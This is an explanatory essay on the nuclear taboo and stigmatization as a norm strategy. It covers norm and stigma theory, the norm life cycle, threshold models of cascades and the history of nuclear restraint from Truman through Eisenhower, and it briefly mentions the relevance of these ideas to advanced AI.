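# The nuclear taboo and stigmatization as a strategy against catastrophic technology

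## What are norms, taboos and stigma in international politics?

The nuclear taboo is the moral prohibition that, according to many political scientists, has helped to keep states from using nuclear weapons first in war. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars and lost some of them. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the taboo explains. The question matters to campaigners, who have tried to extend the stigma from using the bomb to possessing it, and to people who fear other technologies, such as advanced artificial intelligence, and wonder whether the same method would work against them.

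A few words central to the debate have looser meanings in ordinary speech. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a Washington think tank, complained that officials and journalists often use "norm" for policy instruments that are not norms.

### Norms

Most scholars accept the definition of a norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998): a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The definition includes identity because norms apply to kinds of actor, and people may not expect of a rebel group what they expect of a state. The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a regularity. If armies usually attack at dawn, that is a habit, and nobody thinks worse of a general who attacks at noon. A norm has what Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness", meaning that people disapprove of those who break it and praise those who keep it, although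 they stop reacting to compliance once they take the norm wholly for granted.

A norm in this sense can be bad, as were the norms that supported slavery and imperial rule. Whether a norm exists is also a matter of degree, since agreement on it can be wide or narrow, and it can hold in one region but not in another.

The nuclear taboo, if there is one, is a belief that states ought not to use nuclear weapons. It is distinct from the fact that no state has used them in war for eight decades, since states could have held back for other reasons.

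### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines a taboo as a particularly forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. Taboos typically cover things that people do not do, say or touch. The prohibition on first use of nuclear weapons fits this description in several ways. It concerns a danger, and people expect terrible or unknowable consequences if anyone breaks it. It also draws what Tannenwald calls a "bright line", which even a very small nuclear explosion would cross.

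Other features fit badly, as Tannenwald acknowledges. Hindus who observe the taboo on beef do not store it for emergencies, whereas nuclear-armed states own nuclear weapons and rehearse their use. When she wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed nuclear use in general. The 2017 ban treaty now does so for the states that have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has. She answers that a taboo exists partly in people's minds. Leaders began to use the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use to describe, and seeing nuclear use as taboo could affect their choices. In her earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Tannenwald conceded that the norm was not at first a taboo in the strict sense, which implies absoluteness and unthinking acceptance, and that it gained those qualities only over time.

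T. V. Paul prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo". As Paul (2010) points out in *Taboo or tradition?*, a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, yet nuclear-armed states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and their leaders considered it in several crises. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, traces the restraint to a shared view that nuclear use would be catastrophic for humankind, the environment and the user's reputation. In Paul's account, leaders hold back because they fear that using such horrific weapons would damage their reputation, and repeated restraint becomes a custom.

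This disagreement is partly about the word "taboo", and Paul has the stronger case on its strict meaning. But the two descriptions also lead to different predictions. A change in military circumstances should not tempt leaders who find nuclear use unthinkable, but it could lead them to abandon a custom that rests on reputation and interest. Paul thought in 2010 that the custom was already weakening, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

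### Stigma

The Greeks used the word *stigma* for a sign cut or burnt into the body of a slave, criminal or traitor to warn others to keep away. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman gave the term its modern definition, an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that no attribute discredits everyone who has it. He observed that in some American jobs people without a college degree hide the fact, while in others the few who have one hide it. Stigma is therefore a relationship between an attribute and what an audience expects of that type of person.

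Two more of Goffman's observations carry over well to states. First, a person whose failing everyone can see is already discredited and has to manage the tension, while a person whose failing is hidden is only "discreditable" and has to manage information about it. Second, stigma does not always hurt, because some people who fail to meet a standard hold beliefs of their own by which they are normal and their critics are not.

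Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied the idea of stigma to states, using four components identified by later sociologists. An audience labels a difference, links the label to a stereotype, separates "them" from "us", and finally imposes a loss of status and discrimination. A label alone is not enough. The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks countries by how corrupt they seem, and the ranking affects the aid they get, but Adler-Nissen does not count this as full stigmatization. *Bodies*, an online companion to the sociology of the subject, notes that the ability to make a stigma stick depends on social, economic and political power.

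States respond to stigma in different ways. In Adler-Nissen's three cases, Germany accepted the stigma, Austria rejected it, and Cuba turned it against its accusers. Shaming arguably worked on South Africa in the 1990s, but in Iran it may only have strengthened the government. A strategy based on stigma therefore has to account for targets that take pride in being stigmatized.

### Three ways a norm can work

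A norm can restrain a leader who does not believe in it. A president who would like to use a nuclear weapon but expects a backlash from allies and voters will weigh that backlash against the military gain. Tannenwald calls this the instrumental operation of the taboo. During the Korean War, for instance, a State Department official warned in November 1950 that even if an atomic strike achieved the same military results as a conventional one, its effect on world opinion might be vastly different.

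A norm can also keep officials from treating an act as an option. They don't weigh its costs, because nobody proposes it or because anyone who does is told that "we just don't do things like this". In the strongest cases, the prohibition becomes an assumption that officials share but never state.

Norms have their deepest effect on how actors see themselves. Tannenwald argues that restraint in war became part of what it means to be a "civilized" state, and that the nuclear taboo became attached to this much older idea. In the 1991 Gulf War, people said that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons. Political scientists call such effects constitutive because they create roles and categories, and distinguish them from regulative effects, which limit existing behaviour. The taboo also helped create the category "weapons of mass destruction".

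These mechanisms fail under different conditions. A leader who fears the consequences of breaking a norm may still break it if the gain is large enough. Leaders don't weigh an option that no one raises, but this protection may end as soon as one of them asks why not. An appeal to civilized conduct has little effect on a government that takes pride in defying those who define the term. The taboo can also have what Tannenwald calls a permissive effect. By focusing attention on nuclear weapons, it can shield other kinds of destruction from blame, including heavy conventional bombing.

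### Deterrence, the main rival explanation

Deterrence discourages an act by making its likely consequences worse than its benefits. When two states can each survive a first strike and destroy the other in return, the result is mutual assured destruction, and neither needs a moral reason to hold back. Goddard and Larkin (2024), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that the theory contains two mechanisms that scholars often conflate: cost, the damage that retaliation would do, and credibility, the opponent's belief that retaliation would really come. One can partly make up for the other, so even a small chance of retaliation may be enough if the damage would be catastrophic. The theory can also be applied to wars against states without nuclear weapons. A leader might fear that the victim's nuclear-armed ally would respond, or that a first use would set a precedent and make later uses more likely.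 Scholars call this kind of restraint self-deterrence, and it overlaps with Paul's tradition. Realists, who explain international politics by power and material interest, doubt that anything remains for a norm to explain. Tannenwald finds deterrence a compelling account of why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, but she thinks it cannot explain the whole record of non-use.

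### Who has nuclear weapons, and what the NPT requires

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested a device before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

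Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in exchange the five recognised nuclear-armed states commit to negotiating an end to the arms race, with complete disarmament as the goal (MacDonald, 2022, *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*). States that give up the weapons also keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five may keep their arsenals in the meantime, an exception that MacDonald describes as supposedly temporary and that has lasted more than half a century.

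The NPT makes possessing nuclear weapons improper for most states and provisionally acceptable for five. Goffman found the same pattern with the college degree. He also distinguished between meeting a standard and merely supporting it. His example is a businessman who expects monks to live ascetically but feels no duty to do so himself. Many governments without nuclear weapons see the five much like that businessman.

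The bargain is under strain. The treaty's members meet periodically to review it, and their 2026 conference ended in May in deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. By October, with the United States at war with Iran, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the government in Tehran as facing a decision about whether to stay in the treaty. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three areas the treaty covers.

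### What would count as evidence

Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, and it is especially hard to establish why something did not happen. They therefore look for evidence that a norm would produce but deterrence alone would not.

Arguments for a nuclear taboo begin with cases where states held back from using nuclear weapons even though retaliation was not a serious fear. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and an overwhelming lead for some years after, and it later fought Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which had the bomb. The simplest form of deterrence cannot explain restraint in these cases, but other explanations besides a taboo remain. A government may have too few bombs or no suitable targets, or it may worry about setting a precedent.

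Any leader can claim a moral motive in public, so Tannenwald searched declassified documents and memoirs for what she calls "taboo talk". If material interests explained everything, officials would have discussed little besides escalation, military usefulness and the supply of weapons. If a norm mattered, some would have treated public revulsion as a constraint, and some would have said that using nuclear weapons was simply wrong. The most persuasive witnesses are officials who resented the taboo and wanted to be rid of it, since they had no reason to invent it. However, this method cannot explain silence. Officials might never have discussed using the weapons because a strong norm ruled it out, or because the generals thought them useless.

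Violators' behaviour can also be evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, because otherwise it would have had no need to justify using them. Secrecy can be evidence too. A government that hides a programme may be avoiding an attack or sanctions, but it may also be concealing something that would stigmatise it, like Goffman's discreditable person. Excuses and secrecy are better evidence that a norm exists than that it works, since the United States justified its landmines but still kept them.

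Tannenwald also considers who bears the burden of proof. In 1945 it lay on the few American officials who had doubts about dropping the bomb. If it later shifted to those who wanted to use one, and military considerations can't fully explain the shift, a norm is a plausible cause.

Norms and material factors are not fully independent, and archival evidence cannot resolve this difficulty. Public hostility counts as a political constraint, but it may result from the taboo, and an army may be unready for nuclear war because earlier leaders had already treated nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. Tannenwald concludes that one cannot measure the taboo's influence by subtracting the effects of all other factors. That seems right, but it also makes her claim harder to refute, since almost any practical obstacle might have an earlier moral cause.

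### The act, the object and the people

Stigma can attach to a particular use of a weapon, to the weapon itself, or to the people and organisations behind it. Military thinkers have traditionally confined it to the use. They regard technology as morally neutral and distinguish between dropping a bomb on a warship at sea and dropping the same bomb on a city. According to Tannenwald, the opposing view, that the weapon is abhorrent in itself and no use of it is acceptable, prevailed in the nuclear case, but only after a struggle. The resulting taboo covers every first use, however small, but still allows states to own the weapons and prepare to fire them. A norm against using a technology can therefore last for decades without a norm against creating or possessing it.

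Stigma can extend from weapons to people. An article in E-International Relations describes how the leaders of ICAN, the coalition that campaigned for the 2017 ban treaty, deliberately cast both nuclear weapons and those who defended them as immoral pariahs. Companies and whole industries can also be stigmatised. Cambridge Judge Business School's *What Hells Angels and drag queens can teach us about stigma* treats stigma as an audience's perception of an organisation and mentions that it may lead the organisation to conform or close.

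How an actor can escape stigma depends on whether the stigma attaches to an act, an object or an identity. A government can avoid blame for an act by not committing it, and for an object by giving it up. Stigma attached to an identity is harder to remove. Adler-Nissen warns that the identity may remain "spoiled" after the behaviour has changed, and Goffman observed that people who correct a blemish often become known as people who once had it. An actor that expects condemnation whatever it does has less reason to reform.

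## How do campaigners turn a moral claim into an international norm?

A practice is stigmatized only when an audience agrees that it is disgraceful, and someone has to bring about that agreement. In 1998, political scientists could explain fairly well how norms keep order but not how they change. Finnemore and Sikkink, drawing mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, described that year a norm "life cycle" with three stages: a norm emerges, it cascades through states, and finally states internalise it. Different people advance the norm at each stage, for different reasons.

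### Emergence

The process starts with norm entrepreneurs, the people, groups or states that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. One of them, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, did much to establish the rule that armies must spare medical staff and the wounded. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and the Red Cross had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

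Such work often brings norm entrepreneurs no obvious gain. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike. They behaved improperly on purpose because they were disputing the prevailing idea of proper behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink think it very difficult to explain such actions without empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. They add that many entrepreneurs are acting in their own interests, as they have come to understand them. The suffragists had a clear view of what was good for women, but at first most women did not share it.

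At this stage, campaigners rely on persuasion. They need an organisation to work from, and eventually they need governments to take up the cause. They usually get the norm written into treaties or the rules of international bodies before it spreads widely. A written rule defines what counts as a violation and gives supporters a procedure for punishing one. Women's suffrage was an exception. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues was founded only in 1928 and covered only the Americas, yet suffrage spread in much the same way elsewhere.

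### The tipping point and the cascade

Until enough countries have adopted a norm, others rarely do so without pressure from a movement at home. No country adopted women's suffrage before 1930 without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early American meeting on women's rights, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, including some where nobody at home was pressing for it.

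Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a norm cascade. The early adopters, campaign networks and international organisations press other states to adopt the norm through diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by aid or sanctions. The Red Cross, for example, helped states teach soldiers the new rules and publicised violations. Governments give in partly to protect their legitimacy, because citizens judge them in part by what other countries say about them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them. The psychological evidence for these social motives is strong for individuals, who in some experiments will say something plainly false to avoid contradicting a group, but Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is difficult to apply such findings to states.

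Finnemore and Sikkink's much-cited hypothesis is that a norm rarely tips into a cascade before a third of all states have adopted it. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were about a third of the states then in existence. By May 1997 some 60 governments, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. These two cases are thin support for a general rule. Both campaigns succeeded, and the landmine figure counts governments that backed a ban, which is easier than changing an army's equipment. The threshold is also only a minimum, so a campaign that has won over a third of the world's states may still fail to persuade the rest. Finnemore and Sikkink called the hypothesis tentative and said that nobody had a theory of why tipping occurs.

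They also argued that some states matter more than others, and called a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because both produced landmines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a cascade does not need every critical state, and the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty.

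All nine nuclear-armed states are critical by the first of these tests, both to the norm against using nuclear weapons and to any norm against having them.

### Internalization

At the end of a norm cascade, people stop arguing about the norm and comply almost automatically. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful.

Professional training is a major influence at this stage. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, while armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain ends. When members of a profession fill a ministry or an international agency, they bring their sense of what is proper with them. Habit also matters, since officials who cooperate on technical tasks for years can come to trust each other without anyone arguing that they should.

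### A cascade in numbers

One possible mechanism for tipping comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd in which each person decides whether to riot based on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must act first, so someone with a threshold of zero will riot alone. The model applies to any yes-or-no decision whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others have made it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. Signing a treaty is plausibly another such decision.

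Imagine a group of 100 states in which each state's threshold is the number of others that must adopt a norm before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the state with threshold 0 adopts the norm unprompted, which is enough for the state with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have adopted. If the state with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first state would adopt and no other would follow, although the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

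Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. If everyone in a crowd rioted, a journalist would see a crowd of radicals. If only one person did, the journalist would see a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, even though the two crowds might be almost identical. Similarly, near-universal adoption of a norm does not show that governments are convinced of it, and a failed campaign may have needed the support of only one more state.

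Let F(x) be the share of states whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has adopted the norm by time t. Every state whose threshold has been met adopts in the next period, so r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. A small change in the distribution of thresholds can greatly change the outcome. Granovetter modeled a riot among 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six ended up rioting when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was just below 12.2, and nearly all did when it was slightly above.

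The tipping point depends on the states' thresholds, and one-third has no special status. Suppose that 67 of the 100 states have thresholds of 33, 34 and so on up to 99, and that campaigners have to win over the other 33 one by one. With 32 converts nothing further happens, and with 33 everyone joins. If the thresholds started at 10 or 60, the tipping point would be there instead. The one-third figure is best read as a description of some past cases, and the figure for another issue could be quite different.

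The example also shows that persuading a single state can be enough. In the group that stalled at one adopter, if campaigners persuade either of the two states with a threshold of 2 to adopt unconditionally, the other follows, and then so do the remaining 97.

Some states will never adopt the norm, whatever the others do. Granovetter gave people who behave this way a threshold of 100 per cent. If the nine most reluctant of the original 100 states, those with thresholds from 91 to 99, refuse for good, the other 91 still adopt. But if those nine are the only states that own the weapon in question, no state that has it will have adopted the norm.

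Refusals can also keep other states from joining. If the nine permanent refusers are the states that would otherwise have had thresholds from 41 to 49, the cascade stops at 41 states, because the next state will join only after 50 others have. The nine refusals have then kept out another fifty states that would have joined.

States give some states more weight than others, and Granovetter allowed for that too. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent, in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting, would stay out. But if 15 of the 48 are among the person's 20 friends in the crowd, and each friend counts double, the perceived share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. The same weighting can also keep a state from joining. An umbrella state, which relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, may give that ally's refusal more weight than the signatures of dozens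 of distant countries.

### The campaigners' tools

Norm entrepreneurs try to change people's preferences, which Granovetter took as given. Finnemore and Sikkink call these efforts "strategic social construction" because campaigners calculate carefully how to change what other people want.

Campaigners can win support by changing how they present an issue. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that term, because many people value male circumcision. They gained many more supporters when they called it "female genital mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women. Landmine campaigners used graphic images of injuries to similar effect. Sikkink and Margaret Keck have argued that two kinds of claim appeal especially well across cultures: those about bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, particularly when the chain from cause to victim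 is short, and those about legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, run by many of the same people, did not. It would also explain why norms against smoking grew stronger once the public learned about second-hand smoke.

The political scientist Richard Price doubts that some causes are naturally stronger than others. He thinks chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that states singled them out for prohibition partly because people associated them with poison, which was already forbidden. Price calls this "grafting", which means presenting a new norm as a case of one that the audience already accepts. The connection is seldom obvious, so campaigners have to argue for it. A poorly chosen connection can harm a campaign, as the word "circumcision" did by linking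 female genital cutting to male circumcision, which many people approved of.

Campaigners shame governments by exposing the gap between what they say and what they do. They often name individual leaders, hoping the contradiction will make them uncomfortable enough to change course. Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* applies this idea to 25 years of American landmine policy. Activists and sympathetic politicians drew officials into repeated debates about the harm mines do, and successive administrations made concessions to blunt the criticism. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the international mine ban, despite long-standing military opposition, although not all later presidents kept to that policy. Bower calls this method rhetorical entrapment. It works only on a government that has already professed some concern, because one that openly rejects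 the norm has no contradiction to expose.

Campaigners also choose where to make their case. An organisation set up for the cause is free to say what it likes, but it can rarely do more than persuade powerful states. The World Bank has leverage over poor countries, but it has its own priorities. Many of its economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. Ecologists working on Mediterranean pollution avoided such resistance by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists.

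Voting rules often decide the outcome of arms control negotiations. A conference that works by consensus gives every opponent a veto, so campaigners may prefer to write a treaty elsewhere with willing states, as the landmine campaign did. The resulting text is stronger, but the states whose weapons matter most may stay away.

Even skilled campaigners need favourable conditions. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns on issues from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that success depends on high uncertainty about policy, an issue that campaigners can reframe, substantial resources and strategic partners. Campaigners against nuclear deterrence seem unlikely to find much uncertainty, since the governments that rely on it have had settled doctrines for decades. But outside events may create it. Finnemore and Sikkink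 suggest that a major war or depression discredits the ideas people blame for it and makes room for new ones. They also expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly, so campaigners might approach those governments first.

### Failures, opponents and decay

Most of the evidence for the life cycle comes from norms that succeeded, which makes it hard to tell which features of a campaign caused its success. If failed campaigns also used shocking photographs and grafted their cause onto older norms, those methods explain less than they seem to. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that the cycle can fail, and they cite temperance as an example. But one failure is not enough to test conditions drawn largely from successes.

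Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observed that campaigners had overlooked at least as many comparable weapons as they had managed to get banned since the early 1990s. Landmines and blinding lasers had become the subject of norms, while depleted uranium (a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells) and autonomous weapons were receiving no serious consideration at the time. Carpenter traces the difference to a few highly connected organisations at the centre of the activist network. Scholars call them gatekeepers because a cause they decline to adopt has trouble reaching governments. On this account, norm entrepreneurs must first persuade other activists, and many causes fail before any state has considered them. A gatekeeper's indifference need not last, though, since activists later organised a large campaign against autonomous weapons.

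Opponents of a new norm also organise. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), Alan Bloomfield argues that scholars have given norm entrepreneurs a special status and so studied a biased selection of cases. He calls those who defend the existing order "antipreneurs". They have the advantage when that order is well entrenched, since they only have to prevent change. For example, governments have fiercely resisted the most demanding part of the "responsibility to protect", under which outsiders should step in, if necessary by force, when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. The threshold model helps to explain why obstruction is easier than persuasion, since a single gap in the chain of adopters can stop a norm from spreading.

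This adds to the life cycle model more than it refutes it. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that new norms always have to compete with established ones, and their cases include many opponents, but they didn't explain how those opponents work or when they win.

A deeper criticism is that norms can still be contested at the end of the cycle, when they are internalised and supposed to be beyond dispute. Antje Wiener, in *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), argues that the meaning of a norm is never settled, because people in different places interpret it differently whenever they apply it. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) follows the prohibition of torture in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. Officials first challenged it in secret and later defended their methods in public, and a question that had seemed closed became an ordinary subject of debate. Diana Panke and Ulrich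 Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), argue that norms decay when some states violate them, nobody is able or willing to punish the violators, and other states follow.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a norm can be disputed without weakening. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), distinguish arguments about how a norm applies from arguments about whether it is valid. When the United States asked for an exception to allow landmines in Korea, for instance, it left the general rule against them intact. An official who says that torture is justified is challenging the rule against torture itself. The distinction is useful, although a government can ask for so many exceptions that little of the rule remains.

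Decay can also spread from state to state. Suppose that all 100 states in the original example have adopted the norm, and that each stays only while the number of other adopters is at least its threshold. If the state with threshold 50 leaves for reasons of its own, the one with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves too. The next most reluctant state then leaves, and so on, until 49 states have followed the first and only 50 remain.

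Real treaties are probably sturdier than that. Withdrawal takes time and attracts criticism, and by the time a state considers leaving, the rule may be part of its national law and military training. If internalization works as Finnemore and Sikkink describe, many members will comply without checking how many others do. Several members have left the landmine treaty in the past two years, but the great majority have stayed so far.

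## Why has no state used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

The norm against nuclear use is harder to study than the campaigns for women's suffrage and against landmines, which produced laws and treaties that scholars can date. Its main result is that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and other causes could have produced the same result. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled the prediction in his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, and added that nobody at the time seemed to think it extravagant.

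### Six explanations

Almost every explanation predicts restraint when both sides in a conflict have nuclear weapons, so wars against opponents that could not retaliate in kind are more informative.

If fear of retaliation is the whole explanation, leaders should be much more willing to use nuclear weapons against an opponent that has none, at least when that opponent has no nuclear-armed ally.

Nuclear weapons may also have gone unused because they are of little use in most wars. Guerrillas in a jungle, for example, offer few targets worth an atomic bomb. That would not explain restraint where an enemy has massed its troops away from civilians. In the 1973 war, Egyptian forces held beachheads along the Suez Canal, and Israel did not use its nuclear weapons against them. The historian Avner Cohen, whom Tannenwald cites, thinks Israeli leaders were reluctant partly for practical reasons and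 partly because of a "double sense of prohibition" from the worldwide norm and Israel's own code.

A taboo should restrain leaders even when a nuclear strike would be militarily useful and no one could retaliate. If non-use is instead a tradition that states keep to protect their reputations, as Paul argues, the same restraint should hold unless a government is desperate enough to accept the damage. The political scientist Scott Sagan also prefers "tradition" to "taboo", and attributes non-use to material factors and concern about setting a precedent.

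Schelling argues that states have held back because any nuclear use, however small, would destroy a limit on war that both sides value. If he is right, leaders will refuse to use even the smallest weapon in the least populated place.

Luck would leave no pattern in the historical record. If it explains much of why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, the record should include crises that ended before anyone had to decide whether to use one, and accidents that could easily have led to nuclear use.

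### Schelling's bright line

By the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling reports two answers to the question of why a small one, used against a fleet at sea, should still be treated as different in kind. One was that anybody who had to ask would not understand the answer. The other, from the theory of bargaining, was that enemies who want to keep a war limited but cannot negotiate need a limit that each can recognise and expects the other to recognise. Game theorists call this a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" qualifies, but "only small nuclear weapons" does not, because nothing marks the point at which small ends. People sometimes compared using one small weapon to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink. After one nuclear explosion of any size, neither side would know where the other meant to stop.

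Other limits in war have worked the same way. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria so touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling concludes that they were observing a limit they would not admit to.

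The argument also explains some otherwise odd decisions. A proposal in the 1970s would have generated clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it unanimously and, as far as Schelling could tell, without argument, because even nuclear explosions for good purposes had to remain unacceptable. President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, after opponents objected that commanders would be tempted to use it.

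Tannenwald replies that focal points are not natural. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as nuclear weapons got smaller. Schelling would probably agree, since he calls the difference an established convention. His argument is better at explaining why the line has lasted than why people drew it there.

### Korea

President Truman, who had approved the atomic bombing of Japan, ordered a halt to atomic attacks on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. He told his cabinet that another 100,000 deaths would be too horrible, and that he disliked killing "all those kids". He later said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", and he refused to give the armed forces custody of it. He also began an immense build-up of the nuclear arsenal.

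The Korean War was the first test. Neither North Korea nor China had the bomb, though their Soviet ally had tested one in 1949. On 30 November 1950, with American-led forces retreating before the Chinese army, Truman told reporters that the bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide whether to use it. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) calls the statement untrue, but it alarmed British prime minister Clement Attlee enough that he flew to Washington to plead against nuclear use.

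Historians disagree about why Truman held back. Tannenwald stresses his revulsion and the State Department's fear of how Asia would react to a second atomic attack on Asians. William Burr, who reviewed her book in the Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, thinks she plays down the danger of a wider war. The president's advisers were divided about that danger, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose opinion mattered most to Truman, took it seriously. It is also unclear whether there were suitable targets. Burr reports in his review that planners identified some, but he and Kimball state in an article written seventy years after Hiroshima that military leaders could not find practical ones.

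Schelling's account explains the Korean case poorly. He does not recall anyone in Washington giving much thought to preserving a tradition of non-use, and only five years after 1945 there was little tradition to preserve. Moral feeling clearly affected Truman and his diplomats, but Truman also had other sufficient reasons for restraint, so it is impossible to tell from Korea alone which of them kept him from using the bomb.

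### Eisenhower, Dulles and the Taiwan Strait

President Eisenhower, Truman's successor, wanted to be able to use the bomb. In February 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. That October he said that "we must manage to remove the taboo" from the use of atomic weapons. Weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper stating that in a war the United States would regard nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed atomic strikes to save the French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to McGeorge Bundy, a presidential adviser turned historian whom Schelling cites, they hoped among other things to make the bomb internationally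 acceptable.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955 seemed to offer a better opportunity to use nuclear weapons. Communist China was threatening Quemoy and Matsu, small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Eisenhower said publicly in March 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The United States made a show of shipping nuclear artillery to Taiwan. Bundy and Schelling both read Eisenhower's remark as exhortation more than policy. China did not invade, but Schelling still thinks that if it had, Eisenhower might have authorised short-range weapons against the invaders at sea or on beaches without civilians, European allies might have approved, and the taboo might have ended there.

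US leaders' private statements then changed. By May 1957 Dulles was telling the National Security Council that world opinion would not yet accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that if the United States used them it would "be cast as a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". In August 1958, when advisers were excited by new weapons tests, Eisenhower replied that the bombs were powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion. During the second Taiwan crisis, also in 1958, he kept tight control of the weapons and conceded in a message to the British foreign secretary that in using them "you cross a completely different line".

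Eisenhower's and Dulles's statements are strong evidence of a norm, since both men had tried to abolish it. However, they describe a constraint that came from other people's beliefs. That fits Paul's reputational tradition as well as it fits Tannenwald's taboo, and Dulles expected the constraint to disappear in time. Deterrence had also grown stronger by 1958, because China's ally, the Soviet Union, now had hydrogen bombs.

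### The war plans

While presidents hesitated to use a few small nuclear weapons in Asia, the armed forces were preparing to use them on a huge scale. In December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy of answering a Soviet conventional attack with tactical nuclear weapons, and authorised its commanders to plan on using them promptly whether or not the Soviet Union had used its own. The US Air Force, as Burr and Kimball describe, drafted plans to strike Soviet bomber and missile bases first if intelligence suggested that a surprise attack was coming, and pre-emption remained central to American planning throughout the Cold War. The first integrated American war plan, completed in 1960, included attacks on China as well as the Soviet Union and was expected to kill hundreds of millions of people. President Kennedy is said to have remarked "And we call ourselves the human race" to his secretary of state,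 Dean Rusk, after a briefing on nuclear war in 1961.

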